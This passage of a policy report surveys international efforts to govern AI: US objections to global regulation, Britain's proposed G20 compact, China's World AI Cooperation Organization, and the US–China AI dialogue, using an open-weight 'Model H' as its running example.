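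Some governments have since made related promises. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn each other when something serious goes wrong. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026).

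### Why the United States objects

The US government has opposed international regulation of AI since early 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Britain said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

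In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said progress depended on the independence of nations rather than bureaucratic management. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, although the panel only assesses evidence. According to the Associated Press, an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

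An IAIO would have much more influence than that panel, so the current administration would almost certainly oppose it. Some of its concerns are reasonable. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that states might use a monitoring body to obtain leading companies' technology. But the United States also wants to influence how other countries use Chinese open-weight models, and that will be difficult without some international agreement.

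### Britain's proposed compact

Britain hopes to win wider support through the G20, which includes the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

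No country has signed the compact, which has no known text yet. The independent checks could include tests of open weights, but the announcement is not known to mention open weights or recognition of other countries' results. No government is known to have objected to the compact specifically, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could insist on removing anything that resembled international regulation.

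British Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a national AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A British law on testing would give other countries something definite to recognise, but ministers may not want to write one that they soon have to change.

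### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has made more formal progress toward an international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to the World Internet Conference, the organization's purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development.

The chair's statement from the accompanying conference called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and international crisis management. These could all apply to open weights, but the organisation is not known to have a testing standard or a procedure for recognising certificates.

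The United States and other major Western democracies have not joined the organisation. They may fear that it would spread Chinese standards and technology, particularly since MOFCOM has promised member countries extra help with technology exports. The American objection to global governance also applies to the organisation.

The members could eventually form a club of the kind Trager and colleagues describe and all accept Chinese tests of Model H. A rival Western club might reject those tests. The two clubs could then have different rules for selling products built on Model H, but people in both could still download the weights.

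### The US–China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China could matter more for open weights than any of these larger groups, because the two governments together have authority over most frontier developers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

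Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

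Neither government is known to have signed a detailed agreement on AI, and their public accounts of the talks do not appear to mention open weights, safeguard tests or mutual recognition. The US House chairmen who want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would probably oppose any deal that required American agencies to trust Chinese certificates.

Even without such a deal, the incident channel could carry warnings like those aviation authorities exchange about defects. If Washington reported an attack that used a modified copy of Model H, Chinese officials could ask the Hangzhou company to fix the weakness before publishing its next model. For this to work, both governments would have to treat misuse of an open-weight model as an AI incident, and neither has publicly said it would.
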